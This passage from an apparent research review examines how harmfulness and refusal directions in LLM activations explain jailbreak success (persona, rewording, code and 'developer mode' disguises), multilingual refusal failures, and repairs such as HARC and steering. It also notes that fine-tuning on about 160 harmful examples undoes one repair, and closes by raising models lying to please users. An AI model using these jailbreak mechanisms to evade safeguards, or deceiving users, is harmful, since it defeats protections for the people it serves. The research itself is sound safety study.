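Chua and colleagues examined three types of successful jailbreak to see whether they exploit this. The attacker asks the model to play a character who ignores its rules, rewords the request until it sounds innocent, or hides it in a programming task. The table describes Llama's activations at layer 27.

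| Disguise | Harmfulness in prompt | Refusal in prompt | Harmfulness in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | high | suppressed | high |
| Rewording | negative | high | high |
| Code | near zero | near zero | moderate |

The persona attack is the only one in which the model recognises the request as harmful before replying and still doesn't refuse. The model doesn't recognise the reworded and coded requests as harmful until it has started to answer them, and Qi and colleagues showed that by then it usually continues answering.

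The reworded requests are some evidence against the idea that jailbreaks work by suppressing a signal that would otherwise cause a refusal, because the model complied with them even though they had a high projection onto the refusal direction. In Qwen, both the persona and the reworded requests succeeded despite moderate to high projections onto both directions. An auditor who expected compliance only where the refusal projection was low would have wrongly predicted that the model would refuse these requests.

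The comparison also lacks failed attacks. Each type of disguise has its own writing style, which could move activations whether or not the attack works. Showing that a request's position on the map predicts success would require comparing successful and unsuccessful requests that use the same disguise. The map describes known failures but doesn't show which new requests will succeed.

### What training the signals together changed

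HARC stands for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, a training method meant to close the gap. For a harmful prompt, the loss at each chosen layer is

loss = max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r),

where h is the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and r is the cosine between the activation after the template and the refusal direction. A persona attack with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, all of it due to the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of h or r. Matching terms apply to the replies. The method also trains the model on written refusals and penalises changes to its answers on harmless prompts.

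After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions in the chosen layers were much better aligned. In both models, the representations of persona and reworded requests moved to where those of plain harmful requests lie. Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary training on the same refusal examples. The last column below gives refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

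| Model and training | Successful attacks, average of four types | Successful code attacks | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama, refusal examples only | 15.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 9.2% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen, original | 63.2% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, refusal examples only | 25.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 13.3% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

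Average scores on general ability tests stayed about the same under HARC. Training on ordinary refusal examples accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks, but it also made the models refuse many more safe prompts. HARC avoided that increase, though this may be partly due to its penalty for changing harmless answers, which the ordinary training lacked. It is also unclear how much the coupling itself matters, because the loss raises each signal separately and has no term that makes one depend on the other.

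The models improved least on code attacks, whose activations stayed among those of harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues say the loss gives almost no training signal when an activation is perpendicular to both directions. But a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, so the signal should be strongest there. More probably, training on other harmful requests didn't teach the models to recognise code attacks.

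The persona attack resembles the shift described earlier for fraud requests, where a model represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. The code attack is more like a collapse, in which the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart. HARC repairs the shift much better than the collapse, but someone who can retrain the model can undo the repair with about 160 harmful examples.

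### Predicting success when only the system prompt changes

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, come closer to testing prediction, because they recorded failed attacks as well as successful ones. They kept the text of each attack the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation. They ran each model without a special prompt and with each of five ordinary personas based on personality traits, such as conscientious or agreeable.

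These personas had nothing to do with safety, but they changed how often attacks succeeded. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests by default and on 58% when the model had a conscientious persona. The success rate of another attack, on Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 54% to 2% with an agreeable persona. In 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one persona made the attack more successful. Harmful requests with no attack never succeeded under any persona.

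Park and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict whether an attack on Llama 2 13B would succeed, using the activation at the last token before the reply. They had 300 examples, from 50 requests under six conditions, all with the same type of attack. In cross-validation, where the probe is tested on examples left out of its training, the AUROC was between 0.971 and 0.976 at the three layers they examined.

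Based on the published success rates, a predictor that used only the system prompt would have an AUROC of about 0.67, so the activations clearly add information. But each request appears six times, and unless all six copies are kept together in the training set or the test set, the probe can learn which requests tend to succeed and use this to predict the outcome of the same requests under another persona. Like any measure taken just before the reply, the probe may also add little information beyond the model's own output probabilities.

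Average projections for the six conditions correlated with their success rates at 0.94. This is partly to be expected, because a probe trained to separate successes from failures will tend to give a higher average to any condition with more successes. Park and colleagues call the probe's direction refusal-related, but they fitted it to the outcomes of attacks and do not claim that the direction causes those outcomes.

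A harder test used 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as one for a philosophy tutor. The probe trained on personas had an AUROC of 0.890 on these, and the correlation with success rates fell to 0.61. The probe therefore does predict failures under unseen system prompts, though the model, requests and attack were the same.

Predicting whether a new type of attack will succeed is much harder. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes on nine types of attack and tested them on a tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. In those cases, a cue associated with success in the familiar attacks must have been associated with failure in the new one. Probes did better on a Mistral model without safety training.

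Park and colleagues suggest that safety training may not generalise evenly across system prompts. That would fit the thin-training hypothesis well, but it remains a guess because they didn't measure or vary the training.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Different jailbreaks may work through different mechanisms, which would explain the poor transfer between attacks. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that different attacks strengthen or weaken different concepts, and that the same attack may work differently for violence than for cybercrime. They therefore look for a separate explanation for each successful jailbreak.

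Their method, LOCA, needs a harmful request that the model refused and a disguised version that it answered. It uses a dictionary of directions from a sparse autoencoder, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each token of the disguised request and each direction v, it estimates how much closer the model's first word would come to a refusal if the activation had the same component along v as in the refused request:

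estimated change = (slope along v) × (refused activation − disguised activation) · v.

The slope is the rate at which the divergence between the two predictions for the first word changes as the activation moves along v. If the slope is −0.4 and the refused request lies 3 units further along v, moving the activation that far should reduce the divergence by about 1.2. LOCA makes the one change expected to reduce the divergence most, recalculates all the estimates, and repeats until the model's first word matches that of the original refusal.

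LOCA needed six changes on average to do this in Llama 3.1 8B, while two earlier methods usually failed after 20. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine in the later layers. The location of the changes is consistent with the findings of Zhao and colleagues. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly altered tokens in the request, but in the middle layers it relied more on changes to the template and punctuation.

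In one example, a prompt disguised a request about illegal firearms by telling the model it was in a developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a direction that is active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction that is active on harmless requests for code. In layer 3, restoring the refusal took five changes. The last strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, which Kumar and Ahuja could not explain.

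These results are causal, but an edit can restore a refusal without undoing whatever caused the failure, because a strong enough edit may produce a refusal regardless of the cause. The test also relies on the first word of the reply, and a model can begin with a refusal and continue badly. A case study of a single prompt also can't show how much explanations vary between prompts.

LOCA only explains failures that have already happened, because it needs a successful jailbreak to compare with a refusal. If Kumar and Ahuja are right that mechanisms differ from prompt to prompt, a single measure of irregularity is unlikely to predict every failure.

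### Fifty-five kinds of harm

An auditor looking for badly learned topics would want to compare directions for different kinds of harm. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds, including racial hatred, employment scams and weapons. They used each probe's weight vector as the direction for that kind of harm.

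They then measured how many dimensions the 55 vectors occupy. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures the most of the vectors' total squared length, then the perpendicular direction that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The effective rank is the number of these directions needed to reach a chosen share of the total, here 95%. For example, the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a total squared length of 2.02. The first axis captures 2 of this, or 99%, so their effective rank is 1 even though they aren't identical. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an effective rank of 2.

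The harm probes had an effective rank of 1 in every layer but one. This suggests a single direction of harmfulness, in which case a topic whose direction differed would stand out, but the evidence is limited because the design made this result more likely. Each probe learned from only 10 harmful prompts, and all 55 used the same 10 harmless prompts for contrast, so anything peculiar to those harmless prompts would push every probe in the same direction.

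For both weapons and data theft, the ten words that activated the probe most strongly included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which adds to the doubt. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but 65% on prompts from other collections. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was still highly accurate, so the original direction had not captured everything that separated the prompts.

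Steering Llama along the shared direction cut the success rate of one attack from 94% to 50%. The direction is therefore useful for control, but this does not show that a model should represent all harms in the same way.

A request for help with a scam and a request for a weapon design differ in who might get hurt, which details are dangerous and what a helpful alternative would be. A model that handles both well has to represent those differences. These differences don't necessarily change how often it refuses, as with the refusal directions of Joad and colleagues. A separate direction for fraud is a warning sign only if fraud requests also activate whatever triggers refusal less strongly than other harmful requests do, and the model answers more of them.

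Models resist some kinds of harmful request better than others. When Park and colleagues attacked Llama 2 7B with 520 requests, it resisted in all six conditions on 67% of requests about terrorism and 60% of those that endangered children, but on only 12% of requests for malicious software. The first two figures come from just 12 and 10 requests. Park and colleagues suggest that safety training protects some categories better than others, but they did not compare activations by category, so we don't know whether activations are irregular for the less protected ones.

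### How the directions form during training

Olmo 3's developers release checkpoints from many stages of training, so researchers can study more closely where these directions come from. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) computed the refusal direction of the finished 7-billion-parameter model by contrasting requests it refuses with requests it answers. Contrasting the same two sets in the base model, which has not learned to refuse, gives a direction for whatever already distinguishes them.

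Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage of pretraining, the base model's direction stabilised, and its cosine similarity with its own final version rose from 0.93 to 1. But its cosine similarity with the finished model's refusal direction stayed between 0.14 and 0.16, ending at 0.155, an angle of about 81°.

Noise can't explain the difference. When Reblitz-Richardson split the 800 prompts in half 200 times, directions from the two halves agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99 for both models. The two models' directions are still slightly related, since their similarity of 0.155 is about twice the value that a matched random comparison would rarely exceed. Post-training seems to have built a mostly new refusal direction that is slightly related to an existing one.

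A turned direction doesn't necessarily mark poor learning. Here, a direction turned by 81° because the model had learned to refuse. A direction that hadn't moved between the base model and the finished one might be more worrying.

Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between the requests in 42 matched pairs to see what Olmo's refusals depend on. Within the model's representation of moral content, the refusals depended on a single direction related to harm and on little else. Refusals in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen2.5 7B was unclear. A model like Olmo may therefore represent much about what is wrong with a request that has little effect on whether it refuses.

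Llorente-Saguer found that post-training can also rotate the direction that represents harm. Between the base and instruction-tuned models, it rotated by 17° to 39° in three model families but by 73° in Gemma 3. On the tuned Gemma model, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 75.1% for a direction fitted to the tuned model. The tuned model still separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, so the low detection rate came from using an outdated direction, not from a damaged representation.

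### The same activations, 73° apart

Even within one model, the direction depends on how a researcher measures it. The model produces an activation for each token in a prompt, and researchers can reduce these to a single vector in several ways. One is to use only the last token's activation. Another, max pooling, takes the largest value of each entry across all the tokens. If a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), the last token gives (0, 2), while max pooling gives (3, 2), which matches neither token's activation.

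Llorente-Saguer compared these methods in four instruction-tuned models with around a billion parameters or fewer. With the same template and layer, the two harm directions were 73° apart on average (a cosine of 0.29), and between 63° and 78° apart in individual models. Any auditor who did not know the method had changed would see this as a serious inconsistency. Yet both directions separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with average AUROCs of 0.99.

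The procedures for fitting the two directions also differed slightly, but that is not the main cause. A separate check used the difference of means for both. Removing the last-token direction from the max-pooled one left 89% to 98% of the max-pooled direction's length, which implies angles of about 63° to 79° between the two.

The last token of the template is also where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction. The two methods may therefore have picked up different features, harm in one case and refusal in the other, as Zhao and colleagues' work suggests. They may equally have picked up the same feature in different ways. Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities. Either way, a difference between two directions isn't evidence about training unless the researchers used the same tokens, pooling, template and layer for both.

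The choice of prompts can also mislead. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every harmful prompt from AdvBench, a widely used collection, ended with a full stop, and almost none of the harmless ones did. Checking for final punctuation alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before computing any directions. Chua and colleagues also drew their harmful prompts from AdvBench and took the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request, where a difference in punctuation would matter most.

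### When harmful requests are rare

A classifier can also have a good AUROC but perform poorly in practice. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 in Llorente-Saguer's tests, but it caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful. The classifier flags 30 of them, and it also flags 1% of the 9,900 harmless prompts, which is 99. Fewer than a quarter of the 129 flagged prompts are harmful.

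Detectors with similar AUROCs can catch very different shares of harmful prompts. Two ways of fitting a harm direction had average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982, but at the same false-alarm rate they caught 71% and 80% of harmful prompts. Latent Guard, which did so well on persuasion, had an AUROC of 0.96 on these mostly plain requests and caught 58%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 93%. Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.97, but a developer can't work out from that how many successful attacks their probe would catch at an acceptable false-alarm rate.

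ShieldGemma's flags are even less reliable when harmful prompts are rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 prompts were harmful, it would find 3 and wrongly flag about 100, and its AUROC would still be 0.94.

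## Refusals that weaken in less-resourced languages

Languages make a better test of the hypothesis than topics do, because developers rarely publish how much safety training a model received on each topic. A researcher can translate the same requests into many languages, which keeps their meaning roughly constant, and compare languages with far more and far less training text. Models refuse harmful requests less often in languages with less training text. If the hypothesis is right, their internal representations should also become irregular in those languages.

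Researchers disagree about why models refuse less reliably in languages such as Yoruba or Khmer. A model may fail to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these languages, or it may distinguish them but still not refuse the harmful ones. The two failures need different repairs, as with the fraud requests described earlier.

### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages and named the collection PolyRefuse. They counted how often models complied with 572 harmful requests in each language. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was safer but still complied with 56.6% in Yoruba.

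When Wang and colleagues removed the English refusal direction from models' activations, the models complied with far more requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had much the same effect, and the directions from different languages were roughly parallel. The researchers concluded that a model uses nearly the same refusal direction in every language in which it refuses reliably. A direction computed from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly.

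One step in their method favours this result. Before computing a language's direction, they discarded harmful prompts that the model was likely to answer. The Yoruba direction therefore comes from requests that the model was likely to refuse and can't show how the model represents the discarded ones.

If the direction is sound, something else must explain the failures, and Wang and colleagues blamed weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each activation, a is the average distance to the rest of its own group and b is the average distance to the other group:

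silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all activations is near 1 for tight groups that lie far apart, and near 0 for groups that overlap. In Llama it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, although Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average was also higher for Yoruba than for German. Weak separation by this measure therefore can't explain why refusals fail so much more often in Yoruba.

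The silhouette score depends on distances in every direction, including directions unrelated to harm. Suppose two harmful requests have the activations (2, 10) and (2, −10), and two harmless ones have (0, 10) and (0, −10). The first coordinate separates the groups perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. But every request is closer on average to the opposite group than to its own, so the silhouette score is −0.45.

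### Lower harmfulness scores in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) instead measured separation along a single direction. It extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted them into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. The table shows how many harmful requests each model refused.

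| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 languages) | above 1% | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium (7 languages) | 0.1% to 1% | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Low (6 languages) | below 0.1% | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

The lowest tier contains Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Models refused about 10% of harmless requests in these languages, so on average their refusals still depended on harm. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, a difference of only 3.7 percentage points.

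To look inside the models, Aziz and colleagues pooled activations from the ten best-resourced languages and computed one difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. They call an activation's projection onto this direction its harmfulness score. The AUROC of the score was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all of them, even in Amharic, where Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests. Information about harm was evidently present in many cases where the model didn't refuse. (The name of the score may promise too much. They used the layer at which removing the direction suppressed refusal most, so it could mix the harmfulness and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues separated.)

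Harmful requests in the lowest-tier languages scored lower on average than those in well-resourced languages. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how the scores rank prompts within one language.

Suppose harmful requests in English have an average score of 4 and harmless ones an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 2. It refuses 98% of the harmful requests. If the averages in Khmer are 1 and −1, with the same spread, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the model refuses only 16% of the harmful requests. With the threshold lowered to 0, it would refuse 84% of the harmful requests but also 16% of the harmless ones.

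This example combines a shift with some loss of separation, and the real results probably do too. An AUROC of 0.85 is well above chance, but if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, even the best threshold misclassifies about 23% of each group. The title's phrase "not representation failures" is too strong for languages with an AUROC near 0.85.

Aziz and colleagues then added the shared direction to the activations at increasing strengths. In Qwen, refusals of harmful requests recovered in the less-resourced tiers, but they peaked only with a larger addition than in the well-resourced languages, as we would expect if scores in those tiers started further below the level that triggers refusal. Some requests still got an answer after the addition.

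### Resetting the threshold

Aziz and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They computed a harm direction for each of the ten best-resourced languages and trained a classifier on projections onto the space these directions span. They then adjusted the classifier and its threshold by adding 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier labelled a request harmful, the method added the shared harmfulness direction to the activation. Otherwise, it removed that direction.

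Aziz and colleagues measured the result by selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. The table shows averages over the three models and the six lowest-tier languages. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier steering methods, which they adapted to use the same languages and the same number of target-language examples.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Selectivity |
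|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Calibrated classifier | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified models, so the method's 20-point gain over those models is more informative than its lead over either competing method. Without examples from the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma, but it lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. With the examples, Llama's selectivity rose to 41.5.

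The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had classified as harmless. In Qwen, low scores were only part of the problem, because 68% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had correctly classified as harmful but the model still didn't refuse after the push. In Amharic, the classifier caught 84% of the harmful requests, but Qwen refused only 32%.

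Some of those replies may not have been harmful either, because GPT-4o-mini, which judged them, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a failure to refuse. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers who read Qwen2.5's replies found severely corrupted Amharic script, so the model may be unable to write a refusal in Amharic.

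### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are everyday instructions, which differ from the harmful prompts in other ways besides harmfulness. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that length alone separated similar English sets with an AUROC of 0.69. A probe could therefore score well in Amharic by detecting superficial differences that survive translation.

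They therefore trained probes on English activations from Qwen2.5 7B and tested them in nine other languages, with two kinds of harmless prompt. With everyday instructions, the AUROC was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless XSTest prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, it was still 0.99 in French and 0.93 in Hindi, but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results. (One passage of the paper describes both halves of XSTest as safe, apparently by mistake, since the set also contains 200 unsafe prompts.)

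Bad translation doesn't seem to be the main cause. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions were about equally faithful when translated back into English, but AUROC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by at most 0.04 in the other two. Another possible cause is the tokenizer, which used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. When Balani and Panda controlled for translation quality and token count, resource tier no longer had a statistically significant effect. Nine languages are too few to separate these explanations.

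Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades, but they trained their probes only on English. A low AUROC in another language therefore shows that the boundary learned from English doesn't transfer to it. A probe trained on Amharic prompts might still separate harmful from harmless ones.

Their result limits what we can expect from the repair by Aziz and colleagues. A coarse signal may be enough for a model to refuse a plain request for a weapon, but not to distinguish that request from an innocent question in similar words. The 12.7% refusal rate for harmless requests comes from everyday instructions and could be much higher for harmless requests that sound dangerous.

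### Minionese and the case of Swahili

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, also used closely matched prompts. They took 385 harmful English requests and replaced only the harmful phrase in each, so that a letter inciting violence against a group became one encouraging peace towards it. They translated both versions into 17 more languages, sorted all 18 into four tiers, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. (The benchmark also includes other manipulations, but the geometric results below concern plain translation.)

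When harmful requests were simply translated, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of them in the first tier of languages, over 70% in the lower two tiers, and all of them in Yoruba. Separation, measured by silhouette scores within a subspace related to harm, followed a similar pattern. The scores were high and stable in the first two tiers, declined from the third onward, and were near zero or negative in Guaraní.

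Results in the third tier were more encouraging for probes trained separately for each language, whose AUROC stayed at or above 0.85. So the models often had a usable signal of harm in languages where they failed to refuse. In the fourth tier the signal weakened, and for Yoruba and Zulu the probes approached chance in the later layers.

All three models separated harmful from harmless prompts less well internally in Swahili than in the other languages in its tier, which are Turkish, Indonesian and Hindi. Qwen and Aya also failed to refuse 96% and 95% of harmful requests in Swahili. The weaker separation and the failure to refuse occur together, as the hypothesis predicts. Ifebi and colleagues take this as evidence that training can make a model fluent in a language without making it equally safe in that language.

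A more mundane explanation is that Swahili was in the wrong tier, and looked like an outlier because of the languages it was compared with. Aziz and colleagues instead put it in their lowest tier, with Amharic and Yoruba, where it doesn't look unusually bad. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili, more than in any other language in that tier.

Ifebi and colleagues also sorted failures into three types. In an upstream failure, the harm signal is too weak to cause a refusal. In a downstream failure, the model represents the harm clearly but the refusal signal is suppressed. In a mixed failure, both signals are weaker than they should be. Most failures were mixed, a few in the fourth tier were upstream, and none was downstream. In their account, the refusal mechanism is intact but receives too little input to respond.

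This classification uses the same threshold, 0.95, for the projection onto the refusal direction in every model and layer, but activations differ greatly in scale. Oppong and colleagues found that the squared length of the English refusal direction was roughly 6 in a Mistral model, 16 in a Llama model and 300 in a Qwen model. Unless the projections are first put on a common scale, 0.95 would be hard to reach in one model and trivially easy in another, which would change the balance of failure types.

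The correlation between the harm and refusal signals across languages also differed by model. It was negative in Aya (r = −0.79) and Llama (r = −0.68) but positive in Qwen (r = 0.53). If refusals failed only because the harm signal was too weak, the correlation should be positive in every model.

### How far the results conflict

The three main studies used overlapping models but different languages, prompts and measures.

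| | Wang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 14, with Yoruba the only one that is clearly low-resource | 23, with six in the lowest tier | 18, with five in the lowest tier |
| Harmless prompts | everyday instructions | everyday instructions | harmful prompts with one phrase changed |
| Measure of separation | silhouette score | AUROC along one shared direction | silhouette score in a subspace, and AUROC of separate probes |
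| Explanation of failures | weak separation | lower scores and failure to act on them | both signals weakened |

The results of Wang and colleagues conflict less with those of Aziz and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A low silhouette score can occur alongside a high AUROC, as the four-point example showed. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests the model failed to refuse lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, where a downward shift in scores would put them.

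The results for Yoruba conflict more directly, since Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, while Ifebi and colleagues found that probes performed near chance. The choice of harmless prompts probably accounts for much of the difference, because Balani and Panda produced a similar contrast within one model by changing those prompts and little else. The two studies also used different layers. I can't rule out translation noise, but the evidence fits a decline in two stages. Harmfulness scores fall first, while obvious harm remains easy to detect. Then, in the least-resourced languages, the finer distinctions also fade.

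Studies disagree even on how often Gemma complies with harmful requests in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that it complied with 56.6% of them, but Aziz and colleagues found that it refused 66.6%, so it complied with at most 33.4%. Both used PolyRefuse and the same model, so the difference probably comes from how they judged the replies.

### Checking direction and checking projection

An auditor who compared only directions would find little wrong in many of these languages. Llama's refusal direction in Korean is close to its English one, but the model complied with 29% of harmful Korean requests. A projection can reveal what the angle leaves out. Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English signal survives in another language:

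retained share = (r₁ · r₂) / (r₁ · r₁) = cosine × |r₂| / |r₁|,

where r₁ is the difference of means for English and r₂ is the one for the other language. The share falls if the second arrow turns away from the first or if it gets shorter. A cosine check registers only the turn.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a clear case of shortening in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the main Indian languages. The study used harmful prompts paired with closely matched harmless ones. In a middle layer, the harm directions for five Indian languages had a cosine of about 0.9 with the English one, which most auditors would accept. But their lengths were 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 for English, so the retained share is about 53% to 60%. This resembles Group B in the four-group example, which passed the cosine check but still failed.

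The weakened signal could still cause a refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at every step of the reply, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length restored refusals for about 13% of those harmful requests.

In the least-resourced languages, the refusal direction also differs from the English one. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the method of Wang and colleagues on Qwen2.5 14B. In Belarusian, the direction was close to the English one, and the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests. In Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, the cosine with the English direction was about −0.01 and compliance was 87.9%. Tajik was similar, with 92% compliance. Oppong and colleagues tested three models in Twi, Hausa,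 Amharic and Swahili. They found cosines near zero for most combinations of model and language, and retained shares below 10% for all but one. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a cosine of 0.46 and a retained share of 27%. These figures imply that the difference of means was also about 40% shorter than in English.

A cosine check would correctly flag Bashkir and Tajik, but the difference between their refusal directions and the English one is hard to interpret. Ivanova found that Bashkir's direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, well after the layer used for the main comparison, so an auditor who checked a different layer might report a smaller difference. A direction estimated in a language with very few refusals may also be mostly noise. The English direction still had an effect in these languages, since adding it cut compliance in Tajik from 92% to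 43%. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal is shared across languages in some model architectures but not in others.

A check on projection would detect both shortened and turned directions, so it should catch more of these failures. Nobody has yet shown that it is better at predicting which languages will fail than counting refusals on a hundred translated requests. It may be most useful where replies are hard to judge. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40% were real refusals, and about half were deflections or failed attempts to answer. Counting only harmful answers would have made those models look safer than they were, and a low projection might have warned the auditor.

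### What is under-trained when the concept is present?

If a model represents a Khmer request as harmful but answers it anyway, it may have had enough training to learn the concept of harm but too little to learn to refuse in Khmer.

Results from Sarvam suggest how the link could be weak in only one language. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. In a middle layer, English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language, but in the last layer it shared at most two. Refusal training in English might therefore strengthen late-layer experts that the other languages hardly use. Kompella and Mahajan offer this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it by retraining the model.

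None of these studies measured how much safety training a model received in each language. A language's share of Common Crawl is a rough guide to how much pretraining text it has, but a language can have plenty of pretraining text and few examples of refusal. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) separates two hypotheses, that too little pretraining could stop a model from recognising a harmful request and that too little safety training could stop it from refusing one it recognises. Testing them requires training records broken down by language. Oppong and colleagues say that open models of the size they tested have no explicit safety training in African languages. If so, any refusals in those languages must have carried over from other languages.

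Such carry-over may depend on how closely languages are related as well as on the amount of text. Belarusian has fewer speakers than Tajik, but it is close to Russian, which is well resourced. This may help explain why refusals weakened much less in Belarusian than in Tajik.

Resource level predicts weak refusals even less well in some commercial models. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of the difference. Many configurations were the same model with different sampling settings, so the 22 results are not independent.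 Still, a developer who tested refusals only in low-resource languages would have missed English, where Grok's were weakest.

A direct test would train copies of one pretrained model on different numbers of Khmer refusal examples, then measure both the projection and the refusals in each copy. Aziz and colleagues used their 64 examples per language to adjust an external classifier and left the model unchanged, so those examples don't provide this test.

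## Truth directions that break under negation and harder tasks

A refusal that disappears when a harmful request is translated into Khmer is clearly a failure. Honesty is harder to check, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. Researchers have searched models' activations for a truth direction, along which true statements differ from false ones. This direction is often inconsistent, and can change when a sentence contains the word "not", when checking the sentence takes several steps, or when the prompt asks whether the sentence is true. If such inconsistencies reveal poorly learned safety behaviour, models should be less honest in the cases where the direction changes.

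### True, correct and honest

A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia is wrong, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what it represents as true. It is dishonest if it represents Canberra as the capital but says Sydney to please the user, whereas it has made an honest mistake if it represents Sydney as the capital.

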